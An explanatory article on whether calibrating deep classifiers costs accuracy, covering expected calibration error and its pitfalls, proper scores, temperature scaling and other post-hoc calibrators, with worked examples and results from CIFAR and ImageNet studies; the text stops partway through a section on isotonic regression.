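# Does better calibration cost accuracy in deep networks? Evidence from training-time and post-hoc methods

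## What calibration and accuracy measure, and what a trade-off would be

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier, for example, might label a photograph "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives every class a positive probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, and its probability is the network's confidence.

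Accuracy is the share of test examples whose class the model predicts correctly. A correct prediction counts the same whether its confidence is 0.51 or 0.99. A classifier is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than this share and underconfident if it is lower. Miscalibration matters to anyone who acts on the confidence, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a human.

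Training lowers a network's cross-entropy on labelled examples. Cross-entropy is the average negative log of the probability the network gives to the true class. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) attributes overconfidence largely to this training. Once a big network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities on those images towards 1. The network is then also highly confident on new images, but it classifies a smaller share of them correctly.

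Researchers have proposed many remedies for poor calibration. Some of the papers report a small loss of accuracy alongside better calibration, while others report no loss, or a gain. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a set of 80 million tiny images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes with 1,000 test images each. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes, with 100 test images each. Networks common in calibration research reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the high seventies on CIFAR-100.

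The definition of calibration given above covers only the predicted class and is usually called top-label or confidence calibration. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, compares it with a stricter condition, canonical calibration, which covers the whole list of probabilities. Among all images that receive a given list, the true classes must occur with exactly those frequencies. Even a program that ignores the image can satisfy this condition. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, a program that always gives every class probability 0.1 is canonically calibrated but right only one time in ten.

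### Expected calibration error, and how to cheat it

The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers, acc, and the mean confidence, conf, and it averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

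$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a network might make 100 predictions, 50 with confidence 0.99 and 50 with confidence 0.90. If 48 of the first group and 32 of the second are right, accuracy is 80%. The first group's accuracy is 0.96, which is 0.03 below its confidence, and the second group's is 0.64, which is 0.26 below. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is half of 0.03 plus half of 0.26, or 0.145.

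Mean confidence in this example is 0.945, and subtracting the accuracy of 0.80 gives 0.145 again. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) show in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* that ECE equals this difference whenever a network is overconfident in every bin. Any method that lowers confidence on all predictions will then lower ECE, whether or not it helps distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

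If all 100 confidences are now set to 0.80, accuracy stays at 80% because no predicted class changes. All predictions fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE drops to 0. But someone who used to catch 18 of the 20 mistakes by double-checking the 0.90 predictions and trusting the 0.99 ones can no longer tell which to check, and neither measure reflects this loss.

Setting every confidence to 0.80 removes refinement, which is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, regardless of calibration. Singh and colleagues measure refinement between right and wrong predictions using the confidence AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 when every right prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one and 0.5 when confidence carries no information about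 correctness. In the example, the 80 right and 20 wrong predictions form 1,600 right-wrong pairs. The right prediction has higher confidence in 864 pairs and ties in 672, so the confidence AUROC is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 when every confidence is 0.80.

ECE and confidence AUROC can vary quite independently. Singh and colleagues describe hypothetical classifiers with about 50% accuracy. One has an ECE of 0.06 and a confidence AUROC of 77.4%, while another has an ECE of 0.18 and a confidence AUROC of 99.46%. The first has a much better ECE, but the second is far more useful to anyone who wants to discard predictions below a confidence cut-off. This matters in practice because some popular training methods measurably reduce how well confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones.

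### What to report together

Proper scoring rules measure calibration and refinement together. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to predicted probabilities, and it is proper if the average penalty is lowest when they equal the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if only the true probabilities reach that minimum. The two rules in common use, cross-entropy and the Brier score, are both strictly proper. Cross-entropy is called negative log-likelihood (NLL) when computed on test data. The Brier score is the squared distance between the list of predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

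The average of any such score splits into two parts. Write $f(X)$ for the list of probabilities the network gives to a random input $X$, $Y$ for the true label written as a list of zeros and a single 1, and $C=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]$ for the true class frequencies among inputs that receive the same output. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, state the decomposition, which goes back to the forecasting literature, as

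$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}[d(f(X),C)]+\mathbb{E}[e(C)]$$

The first term is the calibration error, the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the actual class frequencies. The second is the refinement error, the uncertainty about the class that remains after correcting those probabilities. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance and $e(q)=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$. For NLL, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $e$ is Shannon entropy.

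The worked example shows the split. It scores each prediction by the squared difference between its confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which is a two-outcome version of the Brier score. In the last row of the table, each group's confidence is set to its true frequency of correct predictions.

| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence AUROC | Squared error | Calibration part | Refinement part |
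|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 80% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.1687 | 0.0343 | 0.1344 |
| all 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 0.96 and 0.64 | 80% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1344 | 0 | 0.1344 |

The flattened version has a lower total squared error than the original because it gains more in calibration than it loses in refinement. So even a proper score can hide the loss of refinement unless the two parts are reported separately.

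Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, applied the same method to a real network. They tested a widely downloaded vision transformer, a newer type of image network than the convolutional ones usually used on CIFAR, on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, then used that estimate as the confidence for every prediction on the remaining 40,000, a procedure they call mean replacement. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, well below the results of the established post-hoc methods in the comparison, but NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275.

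Much of that jump in NLL comes from how mean replacement distributes the leftover 15% of probability. Chidambaram and Ge spread it evenly over the 999 other classes, so where the network is wrong, the true class gets a probability of about 0.00015. These cases alone contribute roughly 1.31 of the 1.45. A version that kept the other classes' probabilities in proportion would raise NLL less.

Chidambaram and Ge object that several influential papers on calibration report only accuracy and ECE, or leave everything else to an appendix. Readers can't tell a real improvement from mean replacement using those two numbers alone. Chidambaram and Ge ask researchers to report a proper score next to accuracy and to measure calibration error with the distance that corresponds to that score, so that subtracting the error from the score gives the refinement part. They also insist on computing the score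 over all classes. The two-outcome version in the table above is fine for a toy example, but they prove that with many classes, a predictor that is always wrong can get a near-perfect value on it by keeping its confidence close to 1/k, where k is the number of classes.

Even canonical calibration, which is stricter than top-label calibration, can be achieved by discarding information about the inputs. In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner (2022) construct a recalibration that groups inputs only by predicted class and gives each group its true class frequencies. The output is canonically calibrated and accuracy stays the same or improves, but all inputs with the same predicted class receive the same probabilities.

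### Why no trade-off is forced

These examples gain calibration by losing refinement. But a short argument shows that no law makes better calibration reduce accuracy.

An ideal model outputs the true probability of each class given the image. It is perfectly calibrated because its stated probabilities are the true ones, and it is as accurate as any model can be because it picks the most likely class for each image.

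The same holds for improvements to an imperfect model $f$. For each list of probabilities $p$ that $f$ outputs, $c(p)$ is the list of true class frequencies among the inputs that receive $p$. We can build a new model that outputs $c(p)$ wherever $f$ outputs $p$.

The new model is calibrated. The inputs that receive a given output list $q$ come from one or more of the groups just described. The true frequencies in each of those groups are exactly $q$, so they are also $q$ across all the inputs that receive it.

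It is also at least as accurate as $f$. Within the group for $p$, the old model always predicts the same class, say class $j$, and is right in a share $c_j(p)$ of cases. The new model predicts the class with the largest share, and

$$c_j(p)\le\max_k c_k(p)$$

Averaged over all groups, accuracy stays the same if class $j$ was already the most frequent one in every group, and rises otherwise. The last row of the table above shows this construction applied to the example. Berta and colleagues prove more generally that, among all functions of $f$'s output, this replacement minimises every proper loss, including the plain error rate, which is proper but not strictly proper.

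If calibrating a network lowers its accuracy, one of the proof's assumptions must fail in practice, possibly because data is finite. The construction needs the true frequencies $c(p)$, but on CIFAR-100 each output is a list of 100 numbers that almost never occurs twice, so the observed "frequency" for an output is usually just one held-out image's label. Any usable method has to pool images with similar outputs or fit a smooth curve through them, and the resulting estimation error can give the wrong class the highest probability.

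Another is a restricted family of models. A network of fixed size, or a correction with only a few adjustable numbers, may be unable to represent the better model that the proof constructs, so the most accurate model in the family may not be the best calibrated. But a restriction does not always cause a trade-off. Berta and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread. The direction of the classifier's weight vector determines its accuracy, and the vector's length determines its confidence. If the direction is better than chance, some length makes the calibration error exactly zero without changing any prediction. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, applies the same idea to deep networks.

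The remaining possible source of a trade-off is the objective. Adding a penalty to the training loss can move its optimum away from the true probabilities, and whether the predicted classes also change depends on the penalty and its weight. Choosing among training checkpoints by ECE alone could also lower accuracy, because a checkpoint can have low ECE without being accurate.

### Three questions that share a name

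People use "trade-off" for at least three claims about calibration and accuracy, and the evidence for one often says little about the others.

The practical question is whether applying a method lowers accuracy. Answering it requires comparing results for the same architecture and data with and without the method, at the setting its authors recommend. Wang's survey illustrates calibration with such a pair of networks on a two-class task. The network trained with plain cross-entropy reaches 83.8% accuracy, and the one trained with focal loss reaches 83.4% with much better calibration. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with high confidence. Wang calls the two networks' predictive performance similar.

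Many calibration methods have an adjustable strength, such as the weight on a penalty, and their effect on accuracy can depend on it. Accuracy may stay steady over much of the range and drop only at the strongest settings, so testing only a weak setting can lead to the opposite conclusion from testing only a strong one.

One comparison is across different networks, with no calibration method applied, to see whether more accurate ones are worse calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, has 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while a vision transformer has 81.8% and 0.038. It describes this as a growing trade-off and adds that the newer networks tend to be underconfident. But the two networks differ in design, and the pattern does not imply that improving ConvNeXt's calibration would reduce its accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge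 tested a vision transformer that also started with an ECE of 0.094, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.026 while accuracy stayed at 85.14%.

### How much of a difference is noise

Many of the reported costs amount to a few tenths of a point, which is close to the limit of what these benchmarks can resolve. A test set is a sample. If a network's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ images has a standard error of

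$$\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$$

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of accuracy is 0.22 points at 95% accuracy, typical of CIFAR-10, and 0.41 points at 78%, typical of CIFAR-100. The standard error of the difference between two networks measured on separate test sets of that size is about 0.31 points at 95% and 0.59 points at 78%. At the accuracies in Wang's illustration it is 0.52 points, which is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the two networks.

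Testing both networks on the same images reduces the noise in the measured difference between them, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The variance of the difference is $\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, so the more the two sets of results move together, the smaller the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons for language models, where the same statistics apply, because they increase statistical power without more test data.

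For right-or-wrong outcomes, the standard paired test is McNemar's, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends over a comparison of two proportions. The test uses only the images on which exactly one of the two networks is right, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. The statistic is the squared difference between the numbers of these images that each network gets right, divided by their total. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If a calibrated network scores 0.3 points below its baseline on 10,000 images, it has a net loss of 30 images. If exactly one network is right on 100 of the images, the baseline on 65 and the calibrated network on 35, the statistic is 9 and the loss is very probably real. If there are 400 such images, split 215 to 185, the statistic is 2.25 and chance remains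 a reasonable explanation. Methods that adjust an already trained network tend to resemble the first case, while methods that need a new training run tend to resemble the second.

The figure of 400 is realistic. Training has its own randomness, from the starting weights, the order of the data and the random distortions applied to the images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Based on Jordan's numbers, when the same recipe is run twice, one run is right and the other wrong on about 4% of test images.

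Very little of this spread comes from some networks being better than others. Jordan estimates that true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the underlying population of images, varies between runs by only about 0.03 points. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points above average on the other half. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the comparison with much shorter training and 10,000 runs per setting, and again found that true accuracy had at most a fifth of the variance of test accuracy.

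In a study of calibration methods, one run of the method can therefore differ from one run of the baseline by 0.2 points or more by chance. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.21 points. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to about 0.09, at least for a recipe as stable as Jordan's. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which are the same in every run, so a careful comparison needs both the pairing and the repeated runs.

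### Why ECE values do not travel between papers

Accuracy means the same thing in every paper, but ECE is a family of measures, and papers often don't state which one they use or state it only in an appendix. Adaptive, or equal-mass, ECE puts the same number of predictions in each bin. Classwise ECE bins the probabilities of each class separately and averages over classes. Maximum calibration error is the error in the worst bin. Debiased versions subtract an estimate of the sampling error, and "sweep" versions use as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. *h-calibration* (2025) uses six variants of top-label ECE in its evaluation.

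Calibration error also depends on the norm used to average the gaps. The usual L1 error averages the absolute gaps. The L2 error averages the squared gaps, and some papers then take the square root while others don't. For the 100 predictions above, the L1 error is 0.145, the L2 error is 0.185 with the root and 0.034 without, and the maximum error is 0.26. Chidambaram and Ge show that, among these norms, only the squared L2 error corresponds to part of a proper score, the Brier score, but L1 remains the default.

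Binning can hide calibration error. Suppose the first group of fifty has a confidence of 0.88 (true share 0.96) and the second 0.72 (true share 0.64). With ten equal-width bins, the groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.08. With three, both fall into the top bin, where the first group's underconfidence cancels the second's overconfidence, and ECE is 0. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for the L2 version of ECE, the binned error never exceeds the true error when data is unlimited.

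Limited data have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated bin of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 will rarely contain exactly 80 right answers. The average gap from chance alone is about 0.03, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in different bins cannot cancel. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes binned ECE as biased upwards and dependent on the binning scheme. Its alternative fits a correction to the network's outputs on part of the data, then measures on the rest how much the correction lowers a suitable loss. This avoids bins and gives an estimate that on average does not exceed the true calibration error.

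Subtracting one ECE from another does not remove the bias either. Gruber and Buettner show that the bias shrinks as the test set grows, and that it is most sensitive to test-set size when the network is well calibrated, so the estimated benefit of a calibration method depends on the number of test images. An ECE of 0.02 in one paper and 0.03 in another may therefore describe equally well calibrated networks. ECE values can be used to rank networks only if they were computed with the same bins, norm and test images.

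## Temperature scaling, which leaves every predicted class unchanged

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, an old convolutional network with five layers, with a recent 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. ResNets have shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable. LeNet classified 55.1% of the test images correctly, and its average confidence was close to that. The ResNet classified 72.2% correctly, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Its ECE was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet.

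As networks became more accurate, they also became more overconfident. Guo and colleagues linked this change to greater depth and width, among other factors. They also found that NLL rose late in training while accuracy still improved, and concluded that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". That conclusion concerns training, however, and the rest of their experiment showed that most of the miscalibration could be corrected afterwards without losing accuracy.

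They trained each CIFAR network on 45,000 images, held back 5,000 for calibration and tested on the usual 10,000. The table gives their results for temperature scaling, with ECE computed over 15 bins. Stochastic depth skips layers at random during training. A Wide ResNet has more channels per layer than a standard ResNet, and in a DenseNet each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

| Data | Network | Accuracy before and after | ECE before | ECE after |
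|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet 5 | 84.43% | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 | 93.79% | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110, stochastic depth | 94.36% | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 32 | 93.04% | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet 40 | 94.09% | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet 5 | 55.08% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 | 72.17% | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110, stochastic depth | 75.09% | 0.127 | 0.010 |
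| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 32 | 72.00% | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet 40 | 73.55% | 0.104 | 0.012 |

After temperature scaling, the 110-layer ResNet has a lower ECE on CIFAR-100 than LeNet does with or without scaling, and it is still 17 points more accurate. Guo and colleagues tested 19 pairs of dataset and network, some of them on text. Scaling lowered NLL in all 19 and ECE in 18. The exception was a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE rose from an already low 0.0085 to 0.0091.

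### How one number is enough

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat p_k=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay the same. A larger $T$ shrinks the gaps between the logits and makes the probabilities more even. As $T$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. A $T$ below 1 widens the gaps and makes the probabilities less even, which suits an underconfident network.

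To find $T$, Guo and colleagues froze the network, computed its logits $z_i$ on the held-out images and chose the value that gave the lowest NLL for the true labels $y_i$:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\sum_i \log\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

Fitting $T$ on the training images would make it too low, because the network classifies nearly all of them correctly. The fitting problem is convex in $1/T$, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Guo and colleagues fitted $T$ in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

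Suppose a network gives an image logits of 3, 1 and 0 for three classes.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at $T=1$ | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Probability at $T=2$ | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

The predicted class is A at both temperatures. If A is the true class, moving from $T=1$ to $T=2$ raises the penalty on this image from 0.17 to 0.46. If B is the true class, it lowers the penalty from 2.17 to 1.46. Over many such images, each truly A or B, $T=2$ gives the lower NLL if more than about 29% are B. Fitting therefore raises $T$ when confident predictions are wrong too often, until the added penalty on correct predictions balances the reduction on wrong ones.

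At the fitted temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected if the labels were drawn from the predicted probabilities. In an overconfident network, the second average is higher than the first at $T=1$ because the probabilities put too much weight on the largest logits. Guo and colleagues prove that, among all probabilities satisfying this equality on the held-out images, the temperature-scaled ones have the highest entropy, meaning they are the most evenly spread.

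### Why accuracy cannot change

If two classes $a$ and $b$ have logits $z_a>z_b$, then $z_a/T>z_b/T$ because $T$ is positive. The exponential function is increasing, so $e^{z_a/T}>e^{z_b/T}$, and the softmax divides both by the same sum. Class $a$ therefore still has the higher probability. This holds for every pair of classes, so the class with the largest logit remains the predicted class for every image.

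Apart from floating-point rounding, the difference in accuracy is exactly zero. It has no standard error and needs no repeated runs, because the model is right on the same images before and after scaling. The proof holds for any set of images, however well or badly $T$ was chosen.

Scaling also loses no information. Given $T$, one can recover the original probabilities by raising the scaled ones to the power $T$ and dividing by the sum of the results, so images share an output after scaling exactly when they shared one before. The true class frequencies within each such group stay the same, and so does the refinement error in the decomposition that Berta and colleagues use. The drop in the 110-layer ResNet's NLL on CIFAR-100, from 1.50 to 1.04, was therefore entirely an improvement in calibration.

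The proof covers one network with one softmax. When several networks' probabilities are averaged, scaling each network first can change which class has the highest average, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) point out in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. Scaling the average instead leaves that class unchanged.

### More flexible calibrators with the same guarantee

The proof does not depend on division, so it holds for any function that keeps the order of an image's logits. *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) defines this family and shows how to build its members. Each function sorts the logits and gives the smallest one any new value. It then works upwards, adding a positive amount wherever two neighbouring logits differ and nothing where they tie, and puts the results back in their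 original places. Every continuous function in the family has this form. Accuracy depends only on the top class, but keeping the whole order also preserves the second and third choices.

The simplest methods in the family apply the same increasing function to each logit separately, and temperature scaling is the case where that function is a straight line through zero. Rahimi and colleagues fitted curves instead. Averaged over 14 pairs of dataset and network, temperature scaling reduced ECE to 42% of its original value, and the curves reduced it to 27%. But the curve did worse for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was 0.051, compared with 0.024 for temperature scaling.

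They also recalibrated with a neural network that had no ordering constraint. Without that constraint, accuracy fell by 4.4, 6.1 and 12.9 points on their three CIFAR-100 classifiers, and ECE was higher than with temperature scaling on all three.

A recent variant is the invertible logits transformation of Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*. It too applies one learned function $f$ to every logit, but $f$ is an ordinary small neural network, which need not be increasing. A second network $g$ learns to undo it, and the loss includes a penalty for failing to do so at $K$ reference points $u_k$ across the range of the logits:

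$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NLL}}+\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(g(f(u_k))-u_k\bigr)^2$$

The idea relies on the standard theorem that a continuous, one-to-one function on an interval is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. A decreasing $f$ would reverse the class ranking and give a very high NLL, so in practice training produces an increasing one.

The penalty encourages unchanged predictions but doesn't guarantee them, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It makes $g$ undo $f$ only approximately, and only at the chosen points. They report unchanged accuracy in every setting of their main comparison. In one CIFAR-10 test, the error was 4.52% before calibration, 4.69% after calibration without the penalty, and 4.52% with it.

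The results were less consistent in the tests with only 500 held-out images. With 5 reference points, ECE was 0.0086 and error was 4.88%. With 100 points, ECE was 0.0117 and error was 4.53%. Weakening the constraint therefore improved calibration slightly but lowered accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. Even with 100 points, error varied between 4.53% and 4.54% depending on when the penalty started, so at least one setting must have changed at least one prediction.

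The main comparison used 5,000 held-out images and five runs, with a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR and a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The third column of results is for a strictly increasing network of the kind Rahimi and colleagues used, which is guaranteed to leave every predicted class unchanged.

| Data | ECE, uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Strictly increasing network | Invertible transformation |
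|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

These gaps probably overstate the new method's benefit, because Zhao and colleagues chose its settings by the lowest ECE on the test images. The strictly increasing network had the same advantage, but temperature scaling has no settings to choose. On CIFAR-100, one run with a badly fitted temperature accounts for much of the 0.047, and the spread they report implies that the other four runs averaged closer to 0.03. On ImageNet, temperature scaling did worse with 25,000 held-out images than with 5,000 (0.069 against 0.028), which is odd for a convex problem with one unknown and suggests that some fits failed.

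A curve still seems to improve on a straight line, since NLL on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.91 to 0.79. The strictly increasing network also reached 0.79, so the main practical advantage of the invertible version is speed. It took 23 seconds to fit on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.

### What the held-out images cost

All these methods need labelled images that the network has not trained on. Guo and colleagues set aside a tenth of CIFAR's training images for this and trained the network on the remaining 45,000. Comparing accuracy before and after calibration cannot measure any accuracy lost by training on fewer images, because both accuracies come from that same network. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) warns against comparing such networks directly with ones trained on the full set.

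Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured the loss. They trained small Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the training images held out, using ten random seeds for each share and four networks per seed. These are the averages for single networks:

| Held out | Images | Accuracy | ECE unscaled | ECE scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 95.23% | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| 1% | 500 | 95.23% | 0.011 | 0.010 |
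| 5% | 2,500 | 95.02% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 94.96% | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 94.63% | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Holding out 10% of the training data instead of 1% lowered accuracy by 0.27 points, and holding out 20% lowered it by 0.60. The standard errors were about 0.02 points, so these losses are too large to be noise. They are mostly avoidable, since 500 images gave nearly as good a temperature as 5,000. With only 50 images, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

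Some fits on 50 images failed completely. In one variant, where the networks had partly different held-out sets, average error rose from 4.8% to 14.3%. These averages are consistent with one seed out of ten getting nearly every image wrong. A positive $T$ cannot change the error, but a negative one would, because it reverses the order of the logits. Temperature scaling is therefore guaranteed to leave predicted classes unchanged only if the software forces $T$ to stay positive.

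These networks were already well calibrated, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt did not test CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images. In *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022) reduced the held-out share from 10% to 2% on both CIFAR datasets and added the freed images to the training set. They saw no improvement for temperature scaling, and ECE rose in about 65% of cases. They averaged only five runs per setting, so they could easily have missed a 0.2-point gain in accuracy.

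Many projects already hold out images to choose a learning rate or the length of training, and Guo and colleagues note that the same images can be used to fit $T$, so fitting it often takes no further images away from training. On benchmarks, *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* suggests fitting $T$ on one random half of the test set, evaluating on the other half, swapping the halves, and averaging the results over five such splits. The network can then train on all 50,000 training images.

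### One temperature for every image

A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. In the three-class example, confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63 whether or not class A is correct. Someone who accepts only predictions above 0.9 will accept fewer after scaling, including fewer correct ones, and should choose the cut-off again.

With more than two classes, scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose a second image has logits of 3, 1.4 and −4. At $T=1$ its confidence is 0.831, below the first image's 0.844. At $T=2$ it is 0.676, above the first image's 0.629, because the first image has two plausible alternatives to the top class and the second has only one. The confidence AUROC can therefore change slightly in either direction, although accuracy stays fixed.

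Rahimi and colleagues show that when a network's miscalibration varies with its confidence, a single temperature $T$ leaves it overconfident in some confidence ranges and underconfident in others. Their clearest case is PNASNet-5, a large ImageNet network that was underconfident before scaling. Temperature scaling raised its ECE from 0.061 to 0.071. This can happen because the fit minimises NLL, not ECE. Their three order-preserving methods reduced the network's ECE to between 0.008 and 0.013.

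### When the test images differ

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution. If the test images are blurred or noisy, accuracy usually falls, but a temperature fitted on clean images does not adjust to lower confidence to match. Khalifa and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and others, say that temperature scaling can fail under even modest shifts. In their tests on corrupted CIFAR images, a version that also uses the network's intermediate layers was better calibrated, particularly under heavy corruption.

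*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in text. Llama Guard is a family of language models that flag harmful prompts and responses. On prompts, the first version had an ECE of 0.286. A temperature fitted on a different dataset lowered it to 0.260, while one fitted on 100 matching examples lowered it to 0.199. On responses, the third version had an ECE of 0.111, which the mismatched temperature raised to 0.130 and the matching one lowered to 0.086. Even a badly mismatched temperature leaves every predicted class unchanged, so it can worsen calibration but can't change accuracy.

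## Post-hoc methods that can change the predicted class

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so if a network tends to give "cat" too much probability and "dog" too little, it cannot correct the imbalance, and the resulting mistakes remain. Methods that adjust the classes separately can correct it, but they sometimes change which class has the highest probability.

These methods usually have only a few thousand held-out images to learn from, and *h-calibration* warns that they frequently lower accuracy.

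### Fitting one class at a time

Histogram binning and isotonic regression were developed for two-class problems, where only one probability needs correcting. With K classes, the usual approach is to run the method once per class, treating that class as "yes" and all the others as "no". Each run fits a curve that turns the network's probability for that class into an observed frequency. For a new image, each of the K probabilities goes through its own curve, and the results are divided by their sum so that they add up to one.

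In histogram binning, the curve is a step function. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and replaces each probability with the fraction of held-out images in its bin that belong to the class. Suppose the bins are 0.2 wide and the network gives an image the probabilities in the first row below.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
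| Share of the class among held-out images in that bin | 8 of 20 = 0.40 | 12 of 20 = 0.60 | 40 of 1,000 = 0.04 |
| After dividing by the sum, 1.04 | 0.385 | 0.577 | 0.038 |

The predicted class changes from cat to dog. If the network overrates cats and underrates dogs, the change is an improvement. But suppose the network is right and the true shares are 0.50 and 0.45. Two separate samples of 20 images would still put dog ahead of cat about 32% of the time. With 500 images in each bin, this would happen about 5% of the time.

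Dividing by the sum also moves the dog probability from its measured frequency of 0.60 to 0.577. *h-calibration* notes that this step can undo some of the calibration. Another weakness is that each curve uses only one of the network's probabilities, so the cat curve gives 0.40 whether the other half of the probability belongs almost entirely to dog or is spread over many classes.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the number of steps and their edges from the data. It sorts the held-out images by their predicted probability for a given class and labels each one 1 if it belongs to the class and 0 if not. Wherever a higher value comes before a lower one, it replaces both with their average. For example, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

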